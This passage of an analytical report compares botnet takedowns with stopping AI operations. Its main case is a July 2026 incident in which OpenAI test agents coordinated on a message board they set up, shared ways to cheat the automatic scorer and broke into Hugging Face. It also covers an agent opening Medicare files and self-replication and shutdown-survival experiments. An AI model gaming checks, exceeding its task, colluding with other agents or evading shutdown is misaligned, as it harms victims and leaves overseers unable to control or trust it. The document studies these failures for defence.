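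Even the December drop may be partly seasonal, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Vu and colleagues applied the same model to Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown, and found dips of 37% in the Hopscotch data and 18% in the Netscout data, about as large as the falls a year later. The other two datasets showed no significant dip in 2021, so the takedown probably had some effect, but Vu and colleagues treat their estimate of it as an upper limit.

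The seized booters did worse than the attack figures suggest. Of the 48 that police seized in December, 23 never returned. The other 25 returned in a median of 19 hours, mostly under nearly the same domain name with a different ending, but their new sites had 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. All 11 booters seized in May returned, in a median of 42 hours, but their new sites had hardly any visitors.

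Customers must therefore have switched to other services. The two largest booters, which by their own count carried out more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds of takedowns at about the same size, and new small services made up the difference. Police disrupted many sellers but reduced demand only briefly.

The seizures may also have changed how people behaved. On a hacking forum where users had once dismissed British police as unskilled, more users now mentioned the risk of arrest, and at least two operators said they were leaving the business. The National Crime Agency had meanwhile set up fake booters that warned people who tried to register. Such changes in behavior are hard to measure by counting attacks, and they may build up over several rounds of takedowns.

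### Conficker: nearly a million machines and no operator

Conficker was a worm that began spreading between Windows computers in late 2008 and infected millions of them. Its later versions generated 50,000 new domain names a day, any of which the operator could have used to send instructions. Nadji and colleagues describe how a coalition called the Conficker Working Group registered all those names in advance, with help from registries around the world. The operator never regained control and eventually abandoned the botnet.

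*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used six years of records from the sinkhole to measure how quickly the remaining Conficker infections disappeared. Conficker suited this purpose because no operator was adding machines or updating the malware, although the worm could still spread on its own.

Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. Asghari and colleagues calculated that the number in the median country fell by about 0.9% a week, or 37% a year, which would halve it in around 18 months. According to Softpedia, they also wrote that clean-up seemed slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP. Some of the decline may therefore have come from people buying new computers rather than removing the worm.

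Several countries had set up national centres to help owners clean their machines, and Asghari and colleagues compared them with countries that had not. They found no evidence that the centres sped up the clean-up. The Register (2015) names the Australian, German and Irish programmes among the disappointments. Differences between countries in technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much more than the centres did. Some internet providers may also have decided that a botnet without an operator was not worth cleaning up.

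Conficker, abandoned by 2015, still had roughly fifty times as many infected machines that year as Microsoft cut off from the operators of StealC and Amadey in June 2026. A ranking of botnets by number of running copies would have put it near the top. But nobody could tell Conficker's machines to steal a password or attack a website, so the threat from the botnet itself was small.

The Register reported, however, that about 284,000 of the Conficker machines were also infected with Gameover Zeus, malware built to rob bank accounts. If that figure and the million refer to the same period, more than a quarter of Conficker's machines had both. A computer that has had one worm for years is usually open to other malware, so the number of copies was a fair guide to how many computers were badly maintained, but a poor guide to what Conficker's operator could do.

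Conficker stayed harmless only because defenders kept control of its domains. Vu and colleagues note that some seized domains eventually go back on sale, and criminals can buy them again.

### Putting a number on resilience

The booter study suggests how to measure takedown resilience, because the researchers had more than a year of weekly figures from before the seizures. Analysts could use four measures, and all except the cost to defenders need a baseline of this kind:

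- The share of capacity lost, meaning how far the operation falls below its expected level just after the takedown.
- The time to recovery, meaning how long it takes to return to that level, or to stop growing back.
- The size after recovery, as a share of what it would have been without the takedown.
- The cost to defenders, in money, staff and time, including whatever they must keep doing afterwards.

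Analysts can combine the first two measures by adding up the shortfall for each week until recovery. If the December seizures cut attacks by 20–40% for a full six weeks, they prevented 1.2 to 2.4 weeks' worth of attacks. The true number is probably lower because the recovery was gradual and Christmas may explain some of the drop. That is a modest effect for an operation involving police in several countries, though the drop came during the school holidays, when attacks are usually a bigger problem.

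The answer also depends on what the analyst counts. After the same December takedown, about half the seized booters recovered within days, visits to them stayed down 80–90%, and attacks across the market fully recovered in about six weeks. Emotet's recovery likewise looked much larger to researchers who measured activity than to those who counted machines. A victim cares most about the total number of attacks, while a prosecutor may care more about whether a particular group is still operating.

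Practitioners disagree on this as well. In Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics*, one concedes that it is still unclear whether takedowns reduce the number of botnets. He argues that cleaned computers, public awareness and new partnerships between police and companies should also count as successes. These are real benefits, but partnerships especially are hard to measure, and a defender could claim them after almost any takedown.

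Researchers know least about what takedowns cost, because police rarely publish it. One suggestive comparison comes from the National Crime Agency, which from December 2017 to June 2018 paid for search advertisements telling people in Britain who looked for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, the campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks elsewhere continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. The result isn't directly comparable with a seizure, because the advertisements held attacks level without reducing them.

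### Takedowns missing from the record

The published evidence probably makes takedowns look better than they are, because companies and police have good reasons to announce a success and few to announce that a botnet recovered. In 2014 Manos Antonakakis, who had worked on *Beheading Hydras*, led a session at a security conference on what had gone wrong with takedowns. The description in USENIX's *Revisiting Takedowns* (2014) states that only a handful of takedowns could be objectively evaluated and judged a success. It adds that the press had praised short-term gains while specialists dealt with the failures.

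Foster, Damballa's chief technology officer, claimed in eWeek's *Botnets Keep Springing Back to Life After Takedowns, Damballa CTO Says* that criminals had rebuilt nearly every botnet that defenders had taken down. He also wondered whether marketing teams were running the takedowns. His estimate may be too pessimistic, because Damballa sold protection against botnets and competed for attention with the firms he criticised.

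Police don't pick botnets at random, and Ife and colleagues acknowledge that this also distorts the results. Police may prefer botnets with servers in friendly countries, which would make takedowns look more effective than they would be against a typical botnet. They may also prefer the most damaging botnets, whose operators probably have the money to rebuild, and this would make takedowns look less effective.

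A takedown can make the tools used to measure its effect less accurate. In 2008, internet companies disconnected McColo, a hosting company that served many spam botnets, and spam worldwide fell by about two-thirds before the botnets moved to other hosts. Ife and colleagues cite a study of one British internet provider, which found that some of the provider's spam filters worked less well afterwards. A researcher who used such filters to measure spam would have overestimated the fall.

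Rebranding is harder to correct for. Ife and colleagues tracked malware by its family name, so a group that switched to a different program would have vanished from their figures. Booters are easier to follow because they need their old customers to find them, and Vu and colleagues watched the operators' Telegram channels for new addresses. But if an operator reopened under an unrelated name without announcing it, the data would show one closed booter and one new competitor. Some operators of the 23 booters that never returned may therefore be running some of the small services that replaced them.

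## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: many AI agents, one operator

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI had started the agents to test how well its models could break into software. Unlike the people behind Emotet, Qakbot and StealC, who wanted their networks to keep running, OpenAI had not wanted an attack. It controlled the computers the agents ran on, so it could switch them off without a warrant, but it did not stop the test until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own.

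Two accounts published on 26 August 2026 cover most of what happened. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read the transcripts, and warned that this may have introduced errors. METR did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the evidence about the response comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

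### How the agents came to join in

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program by using a particular flaw. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

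On 8 July one agent set up a message board on an internal service that the others could reach. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They shared ways to cheat and gave each other assignments. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

The agents turned to Hugging Face because it hosted material related to the test. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were looking for the solutions. METR later concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

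METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them joined once it was under way. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined to help the others. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

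The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They did less damage than that access would have allowed. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the tests (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed, and a Hugging Face employee noted that the agents had only simulated destructive commands to the company's cloud systems (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

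### An earlier shutdown that did not last

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

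On 4 July the agents overloaded the internal service and it went down. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which was in effect a small takedown. But the incident response managers still did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had come across it a week earlier.

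OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet early the next day and had a new message board by the afternoon. Rebuilding therefore took about three days from the shutdown and less than two from the restart.

OpenAI had trained the new agents' model while the earlier message board was in use, and it found that this training had rewarded improvised communication between agents. OpenAI had removed the messages and credentials but kept the model, which had learned to look for such channels. Emotet's operators likewise kept their skills after losing their servers, although in this case OpenAI itself restarted the operation.

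Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

### The response from both sides

Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated the same agents for about a day without knowing it. The table follows both companies and is based on OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's account. The time of the last action on 13 July comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of a later Hugging Face report.

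| Date (UTC) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents enter its production systems | Does not know about the attack |
| 13 July | Cuts off the agents' access; last recorded action at 14:14 | Does not know about the attack |
| 16 July | Discloses the attack, with the operator unknown | Learns of the disclosure |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
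| 19 July | – | Receives an alert about its own systems at 12:03 and starts stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Connects its agents to the attack and blocks the test completely |
| 21 July | – | Announces that its models were responsible |
| 23–29 July | Publishes a detailed timeline on 27 July | Shuts down the research model and its relatives |

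The dates differ slightly between sources. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July. Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations outside its own systems.

### Noticing, tracing, deciding and switching off

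To stop an AI operation, someone has to notice it, trace it to an operator, have the authority to act and then switch it off. A delay at any stage gives the agents more time, and in July some stages took much longer than others.

Hugging Face probably noticed the attack on Monday 13 July, about two days after it began. On Thursday 16 July, it wrote that it had detected the attack "earlier this week", after the agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had given them high enough priority or put them together. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

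OpenAI never detected the attack on Hugging Face directly. Agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems triggered an alert on 19 July, and at first nothing linked it to the earlier attack. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find out about the attack.

The operator was identified a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company did not know which model had powered the agents, and that it might have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but there is no public sign that police traced it to OpenAI before OpenAI itself did.

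Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then ran an open-weight model on their own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than days. Defenders without the hardware to run such a model would have been slower.

The answer came from a phone-book sort of coincidence.

 

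OpenAI and Hugging Face each had a list of stolen credentials, and some entries were on both. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The companies had been in contact for about three days by then, but OpenAI had inquired only as a possible victim.

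A week is fast compared with the nearly two years that British investigators and their partners spent mapping Emotet. But OpenAI had complete logs, had no reason to hide, and contacted Hugging Face, which an operator who wanted the attack to continue would not have done.

The longest delay was in deciding to act. OpenAI considered stopping an ExploitGym test on 27 June but didn't begin stopping the tests until 19 July, 22 days later. It didn't need anyone's permission, because it was running the tests on its own models and machines. It is unclear whether the on-call staff in June lacked the authority to stop the test or thought it was harmless. Such a test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert about hacking would have been easy to dismiss.

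OpenAI now plans to set out who may pause or end an activity when a model misbehaves. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is probably the most useful change, because staff no longer need proof of danger to stop a test. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would help only if someone acted on the warning, and the 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach without preventing it.

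Hugging Face had authority only over its own systems, so it could shut the agents out but couldn't switch them off. Schneier thought the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. He also asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988. The comparison is imperfect, because Robert Morris released his worm on purpose and OpenAI meant to keep its agents contained. Even so, the victim of the next such attack may well want to know who is liable.

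OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, from OpenAI's systems. Some of them ran on a different internal model and had used material that earlier agents had left behind. The incomplete clean-up therefore made the later break-in easier.

Stopping the test did not immediately stop every copy of the research model. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, and it ended training and use of the model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version that was still receiving a little traffic. There is no sign that it did any harm. Although OpenAI controlled all the machines, it needed ten days from the alert to find the last copy. It is now building tools to find and stop tests across the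 whole company.

The attack shrank before anyone intervened. Early on 12 July, many agents' runs ended at about the same time, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. METR could not find out why the runs ended. Neither company's response explains the fall, but Hugging Face did end the remaining activity the next day.

### One agent and the Medicare files

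OpenAI took longer to learn of a much smaller case. On 18 June 2026, one of its agents opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, between six and eleven weeks later, and reported it on 10 September.

The difference in scale may explain part of the delay. The agents at Hugging Face left thousands of traces in four and a half days and set off alarms at two companies. A single agent that opens some files can look much like an ordinary visitor. Hugging Face's public disclosure also gave OpenAI something to compare with its own findings.

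By August there was probably nothing left to switch off, because an agent's run normally ends with its task. A faster shutdown procedure would have helped only if someone had noticed the agent on the day. The people whose information might have been in those files needed to be told quickly, as the victims of StealC did.

### What the two markers would have shown

Counting copies would have helped little in either case. On 8 July, the count would have included the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had deliberately launched for the ExploitGym test. The 700 that attacked Hugging Face were at most a few per cent of them, and the count would have been just as high if every agent had stayed within its task. In the Medicare case, the count would have been one.

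Copies of the same model can also behave very differently. In OpenAI's experiments after the attack, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. These are the company's own early results. If they hold up, an agent in the July test was far more dangerous than one in ordinary service, even though each counts as one agent.

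A rating of the agents' takedown resilience would have been low in both cases, and it would have correctly predicted that OpenAI could stop them. The agents depended on one company's machines and on models that the company could lock away. Nobody had to find agents in another country or on a victim's computer, although the programs they left at Hugging Face still had to be removed. Their return on 8 July suggests some resilience, but it happened only because OpenAI restarted the tests.

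The rating would not have shown how long OpenAI would take to use its control. Agents in the July tests reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and responders began stopping the tests almost twelve days later. The last five and a half hours, about 2% of that time, came after the final alert. All the harm to Hugging Face happened before that alert, while the operation was in theory easy to stop.

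## Self-replication experiments and what they leave unmeasured

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because the model behind them stayed on OpenAI's machines. That would not work against a model that could install a working copy of itself on somebody else's computer. In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that several open-weight models could do this from start to finish. Other researchers have tested parts of the same ability, and a few have let AI agents try to earn enough money to cover their own costs.

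### Scores for separate steps

In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover four abilities: acquiring resources, obtaining a model's parameters, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running for a long time. One task is to open a simulated cloud account, and another is to get past a simple identity check. The institute tested five leading models and concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat. The models succeeded at many of the tasks but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

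The institute scored each task separately, so a model could do well without ever producing a running copy of itself. The scores can also make a model look more reliable than it is. *RepliBench* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups, but this score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds in only 7% of single tries would score above 50%. *SOCK* (2025), a smaller benchmark, combines five tasks into one replication score.

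Air and colleagues also cite the AI Security Institute's finding that measured replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that no model tried to replicate spontaneously. The institute cautions that it has seen this improvement only in controlled, simplified environments.

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, similarly concluded that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and that the gap between laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence remained large. Its chart of replication abilities shows Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which newer models had overtaken by then.

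### Palisade's test of the whole sequence

Air and colleagues set up a server with a deliberate security flaw, told an agent where to find it, and instructed the agent to break in and install a copy of a model there. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

| Model installing the copy | Working copy, leaving out refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |
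| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 72% |

The usual figures leave out runs in which the model refused the task. That is reasonable for measuring ability, because a determined user can often get around a refusal, especially with an open-weight model. But GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting those runs lowers its overall success rate to 15%.

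The Claude and GPT agents installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves as the other agents did, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their models' parameters. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% therefore measures how well it can set up an open-weight model on a server it has broken into.

Breaking in was usually the easier part. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, produced one in 29 of 36. Most of that improvement must have come from copying and setting up the model, since there was hardly any room to improve at breaking in.

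The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They used Qwen3.5-122B copies from earlier successful runs to attack new servers, and 9% of runs succeeded at the second server and 6% at the third. If a copy had only one try at each server, about one attempt in a thousand would get through all three. But copies can try again, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did better at the first server.

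In the best-known demonstration, that smaller model spread from a machine in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers then ended the experiment. A single chain shows that this is possible but not how often it would work.

The servers were easy targets because each had a single simple flaw and none of the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company would normally have. An agent outside the laboratory would also have to find vulnerable machines with suitable graphics processors, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle.

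### What has changed since February

The next experiment was less artificial in one respect, because the agents had to find their own way through a network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, controlled by an open-weight model, that ran for seven days at a time on 33 isolated machines. These included servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, all with common security weaknesses. Over 15 runs, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines on average, about 62% of the network, and one run reached seven generations of copies. The paper is a preprint and omits some details so that criminals can't use them.

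The two experiments make part of February's judgement out of date. Models can now complete the whole sequence at least some of the time, and copies can make further copies. The worm and Palisade's agents took over machines instead of renting them, so they never had to pass an identity check. Models' weakness at such checks is therefore less reassuring than it seemed in February. The report's other point, that these abilities have appeared only in laboratory settings, still holds for both experiments.

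The July attack on Hugging Face adds evidence that agents can break into a real company's defended systems. The agents did not install their model there, so the attack provides little evidence about the copying stage.

### Agents that have to pay their way

Identity checks still matter to an agent that tries to operate legally. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks from March 2026. They gave the agents no task except to keep going, and removed a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation. The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, which paid for the models they ran on.

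The money ran out before any of the agents had earned enough to continue, so from 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. Around the 85th day, one agent became the first to earn money on its own when a stranger bought its book of essays for $5, a third of a day's allowance.

Sign-up forms, phone verification and tests meant to exclude bots obstructed the agents throughout, and Masumori and colleagues created accounts for them. The researchers could also halt any agent. All six agents failed to earn enough to support themselves, although nobody was trying to stop them. The researchers think the agents' limits were partly to blame, so stronger models may do better.

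Spore.fun, launched in 2024, gave agents a different source of income. Marvin Tong of Phala Network, a blockchain project, designed it as a contest between AI agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts. Each agent issues a token that people can buy, and uses the proceeds to pay for its running. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) sets out the rules:

- If the total value of an agent's tokens reached 500,000 (presumably dollars), the agent could produce two successors.
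- The people who held its tokens voted on what the successors would be like.
- If the value fell below a set level, the agent "died" and its remaining assets went to its parent.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), drawing on an earlier case study of the platform, reports that some agents survived, others died out, and descendants came to behave differently from one another. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) stresses that the pressure on these agents came from the outside world, not from a test designed in advance.

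Spore.fun is evidence that software agents can hold money and produce successors with little human direction. But an agent's survival depended largely on whether people wanted its token, and crypto traders will buy a novelty for reasons that have little to do with whether the agent does useful work. Human token holders also helped design the successors. The market and the platform's rules caused all of the agents' deaths, and police played no part.

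Hu and Fangting argue that nobody can shut down such an agent, because it runs on a blockchain and special hardware hides its keys even from the person who launched it. Most of their paper is speculative design. They acknowledge that companies could still obstruct the agent. Websites could delist it, and stablecoin issuers could freeze its funds, as apparently happened to money from the Qakbot case.

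An agent that takes over other people's machines doesn't need income, but it makes opponents of their owners, who want it gone, whereas a cloud company wants to keep a paying customer.

### Copies gained and copies lost

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use a simple growth equation that helps to show what the experiments have left out. In its basic form, each agent tries on its own to add more agents:

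τ · dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Here N is the number of active agents and τ is how long an attempt takes. An attempt succeeds with probability q and then adds κ agents on average, while a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost in the same period. N grows only if κq is greater than μ. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states much the same condition in words, that copies must appear faster than defenders take them down.

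Air and colleagues at Palisade reported that one replication took 30 to 60 minutes and that the lowest success rate in their chain was 6%. If each copy makes one attempt an hour and each success adds one copy, the number of copies grows unless defenders remove more than 6% of them every hour, which would mean the average copy lasts less than about 17 hours. Air and colleagues note that companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion, so on these figures new copies would appear much faster than defenders removed them.

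That result depends on assumptions nobody has tested outside a laboratory. It assumes an endless supply of suitable machines, all as poorly defended as Palisade's. It also takes the ten-day figure from ordinary intrusions, but an intruder that moves a very large file and keeps a graphics processor busy may be easier to notice.

Crawley and Tanaka also assume that the loss rate μ stays constant, as it might if agents ran out of money or owners discovered them one at a time. Botnet takedowns caused sudden losses instead. Emotet lost few machines to police for years and then essentially all of them at once. An average loss rate would not have predicted the collapse or the rebuilding that followed.

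If cooperation makes a group of agents better at breaking into computers, its chance of success rises with the number of agents, N. The main result is that a small group then shrinks while a larger group of equally capable agents keeps growing. This is probably the best theoretical argument for counting copies, since there would be a critical number above which an outbreak keeps growing.

But the critical number depends on how quickly agents are lost. A group grows only if its chance of success exceeds μ/κ, so if defenders remove agents twice as fast, the group needs twice the chance of success. To judge whether a group is above the threshold, a regulator therefore needs an estimate of how quickly defenders could remove its agents, as well as a count of them. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and recommend estimating the threshold by testing gradually larger groups in controlled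 environments.

### Two tests in which something was removed

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring survival. The researchers, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, asked agents to keep a service available while an automatic process periodically shut down running copies. They tested 21 model versions, mostly from 2025 or earlier.

Most models noticed the shutdowns, and 18 of the 21 started more copies in at least some runs. Only seven found a solution the researchers counted as lasting. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 70% of runs.

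Making more copies did not reliably help, and ranking the models by how many copies they made would give the wrong order of survival. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest total of excess copies but succeeded in only 20% of runs. Mistral Small started new copies in every run and never succeeded.

The automatic process was a weak opponent because it followed a fixed routine on one group of machines, and nobody went after the copies it missed. The agents were told to keep the service running, so the experiment measured what they could do when asked, not whether they would resist shutdown on their own.

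*EVOMAL* (2026) describes a removal test with a different kind of copy. Some coding agents save useful instructions, called skills, in a library and reuse them later. The researchers planted malicious skills, withdrew the originals after the first round, and replaced half of the library in each of five rounds. With the Qwen3 model, the infection rate still rose to 68%. The model that copied malicious skills most often had no lasting infection.

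The difference was whether agents could still find the copied skills after the originals disappeared. The skills were files that agents passed on, not models copying themselves, but the result fits Liu and colleagues' finding that making many copies and surviving a removal are different abilities.

### The missing defender

| Study | What the researchers measured | What worked against the agents |
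|---|---|---|
| RepliBench, AI Security Institute | Completed tasks | Simulated checks and security barriers |
| Air and colleagues | Working copies | One simple server at a time |
| Guan and colleagues | Machines reached and generations of copies | The network's existing barriers |
| Liu and colleagues | Extra copies and continued service | An automatic shutdown process |
| *EVOMAL* | Infection after the source was withdrawn | One withdrawal, then routine replacement |
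| Masumori and colleagues | Activity and income | Running costs and sign-up barriers |
| Spore.fun, Hu and Fangting | Survival and extinction | The market and the platform's rules |

None of these results measures survival against an organised defender who seizes servers, closes accounts and freezes money. Anthropic has also run contained self-replication tests, but *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) describes them as examining steps toward spreading. No public experiment appears to have had people hunt for the remaining copies and change their approach as the agents adapted.

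Some of the studies nevertheless include claims about how such a contest would end. Air and colleagues write that replicating agents would have "no single off switch", and Guan and colleagues say that their worm has no single point of control. Both claims are plausible, since each copy on a machine with a suitable processor can run by itself. But the worm's copies on small devices relied on copies on more powerful machines, so parts of the worm shared a dependency.

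Similar descriptions were accurate for the peer-to-peer botnets, but defenders sinkholed Gameover Zeus in 2014, and CrowdStrike sinkholed Sality on 31 August 2026. An AI worm might be harder to isolate, because its copies may not need to communicate with one another. It might also be easier, because each independent copy needs scarcer hardware than ordinary malware does. The experiments so far don't show which difference matters more.

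Researchers could test this without releasing anything onto the internet. Guan and colleagues plan to publish their test network, and a government institute could add a team of defenders with simulated police powers. The institute could then record the same four measures used to judge a botnet takedown, from the capacity lost to the cost of the defence. It should probably publish the results without explaining how any copies survived, since those details would be most useful to criminals.

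A test of this kind would still leave out people like the operators who rebuilt Emotet. In a laboratory, researchers can measure what happens to an AI agent's copies and simulated accounts, but they would find it much harder to reproduce a human backer who still has savings, customers and a reason to start again.

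## Which takedown methods carry over to AI operations

A takedown cuts an operation off from something it needs. Emotet's infected computers needed a few central servers, Sality's needed to find one another, and Qakbot's operators needed to be the only ones holding their encryption keys. A self-sustaining AI operation would need some of the same things, and a few that botnets didn't. No such operation is publicly known, so this comparison relies on laboratory results and how defenders act against ordinary criminals.

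| What the operation needs | Still works | Weakens | No equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Disconnecting rented servers | Seizing a few central servers, if each copy runs alone | – |
| Access to a model | Closing the account, if a company runs the model | Closing one account, if the agent can switch companies | Recalling an open-weight model |
| Network and domains | Blocking machines that defenders have found | Sinkholing and domain seizures | An uninstaller sent as a command, if copies take no orders |
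| Money | Freezing funds that a company holds | Freezing funds, if copies run on hijacked machines | – |
| People | Arresting a human sponsor | Cutting off human helpers | Deterring or arresting the agent |

### Computing hardware

A bot is a small program that runs on almost any computer, which is how Kimwolf's operators could build a network out of television boxes. However, *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024) points out that large language models need particular graphics processors for training and, depending on the model's size, for everyday use. These processors are expensive, and many are in data centres whose owners keep track of them.

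Disconnecting servers should therefore work better against an AI operation that rents its hardware than it did against most botnets. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as technically fairly straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres. A hosting company can first slow or suspend a suspicious account, and cut the power only on strong evidence of a serious danger. But it has to know which customer is running the agent, or it will disconnect innocent customers too. Even large cloud companies mostly check only that a new customer can pay. Such checks have obstructed agents in experiments but reveal little about what the customer plans to run.

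Seizure works less well once copies run on hijacked machines, because defenders have to find each one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests tracing internet addresses and looking for text with a hidden mark that identifies the model. It warns that tracking copies down could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

Scarce hardware still limits how far an operation can spread. Smaller models can run on more machines but are generally less capable, so an operation that spread to ordinary computers would probably be weaker. Training a better model takes large clusters of linked processors, which only a few companies and well-funded organisations have. An operation trying to improve itself this way would have to get time on one of those clusters, and the cluster's owner would have a good chance of noticing.

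### Access to a model

An agent that uses a company's model has to send every request to that company and stops working when the company refuses, whereas criminals who have a copy of some malware can run it without anyone's permission. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably backed by the Chinese state, in which AI agents did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. Within roughly ten days it had banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

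A company can also withdraw a model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 wasn't available worldwide again until 1 July. No defender has ever had an equivalent power over a botnet. But withdrawing a model is a crude measure, because nearly everyone who loses access has done nothing wrong.

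Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Closing an account achieves less if the agent can move to another company's model, so providers would need to warn one another. But the strongest models still run mainly on their developers' own systems or those of their cloud partners, so for now an operation that avoided these companies would have to use a weaker model.

Defenders have one small advantage when an operation runs on an open-weight model. Once they identify the model, they can download it and look for inputs that make it malfunction. But finding such inputs usually takes hundreds or thousands of attempts, and an input that works in the laboratory still has to reach the agent, so defenders shouldn't rely on this method yet.

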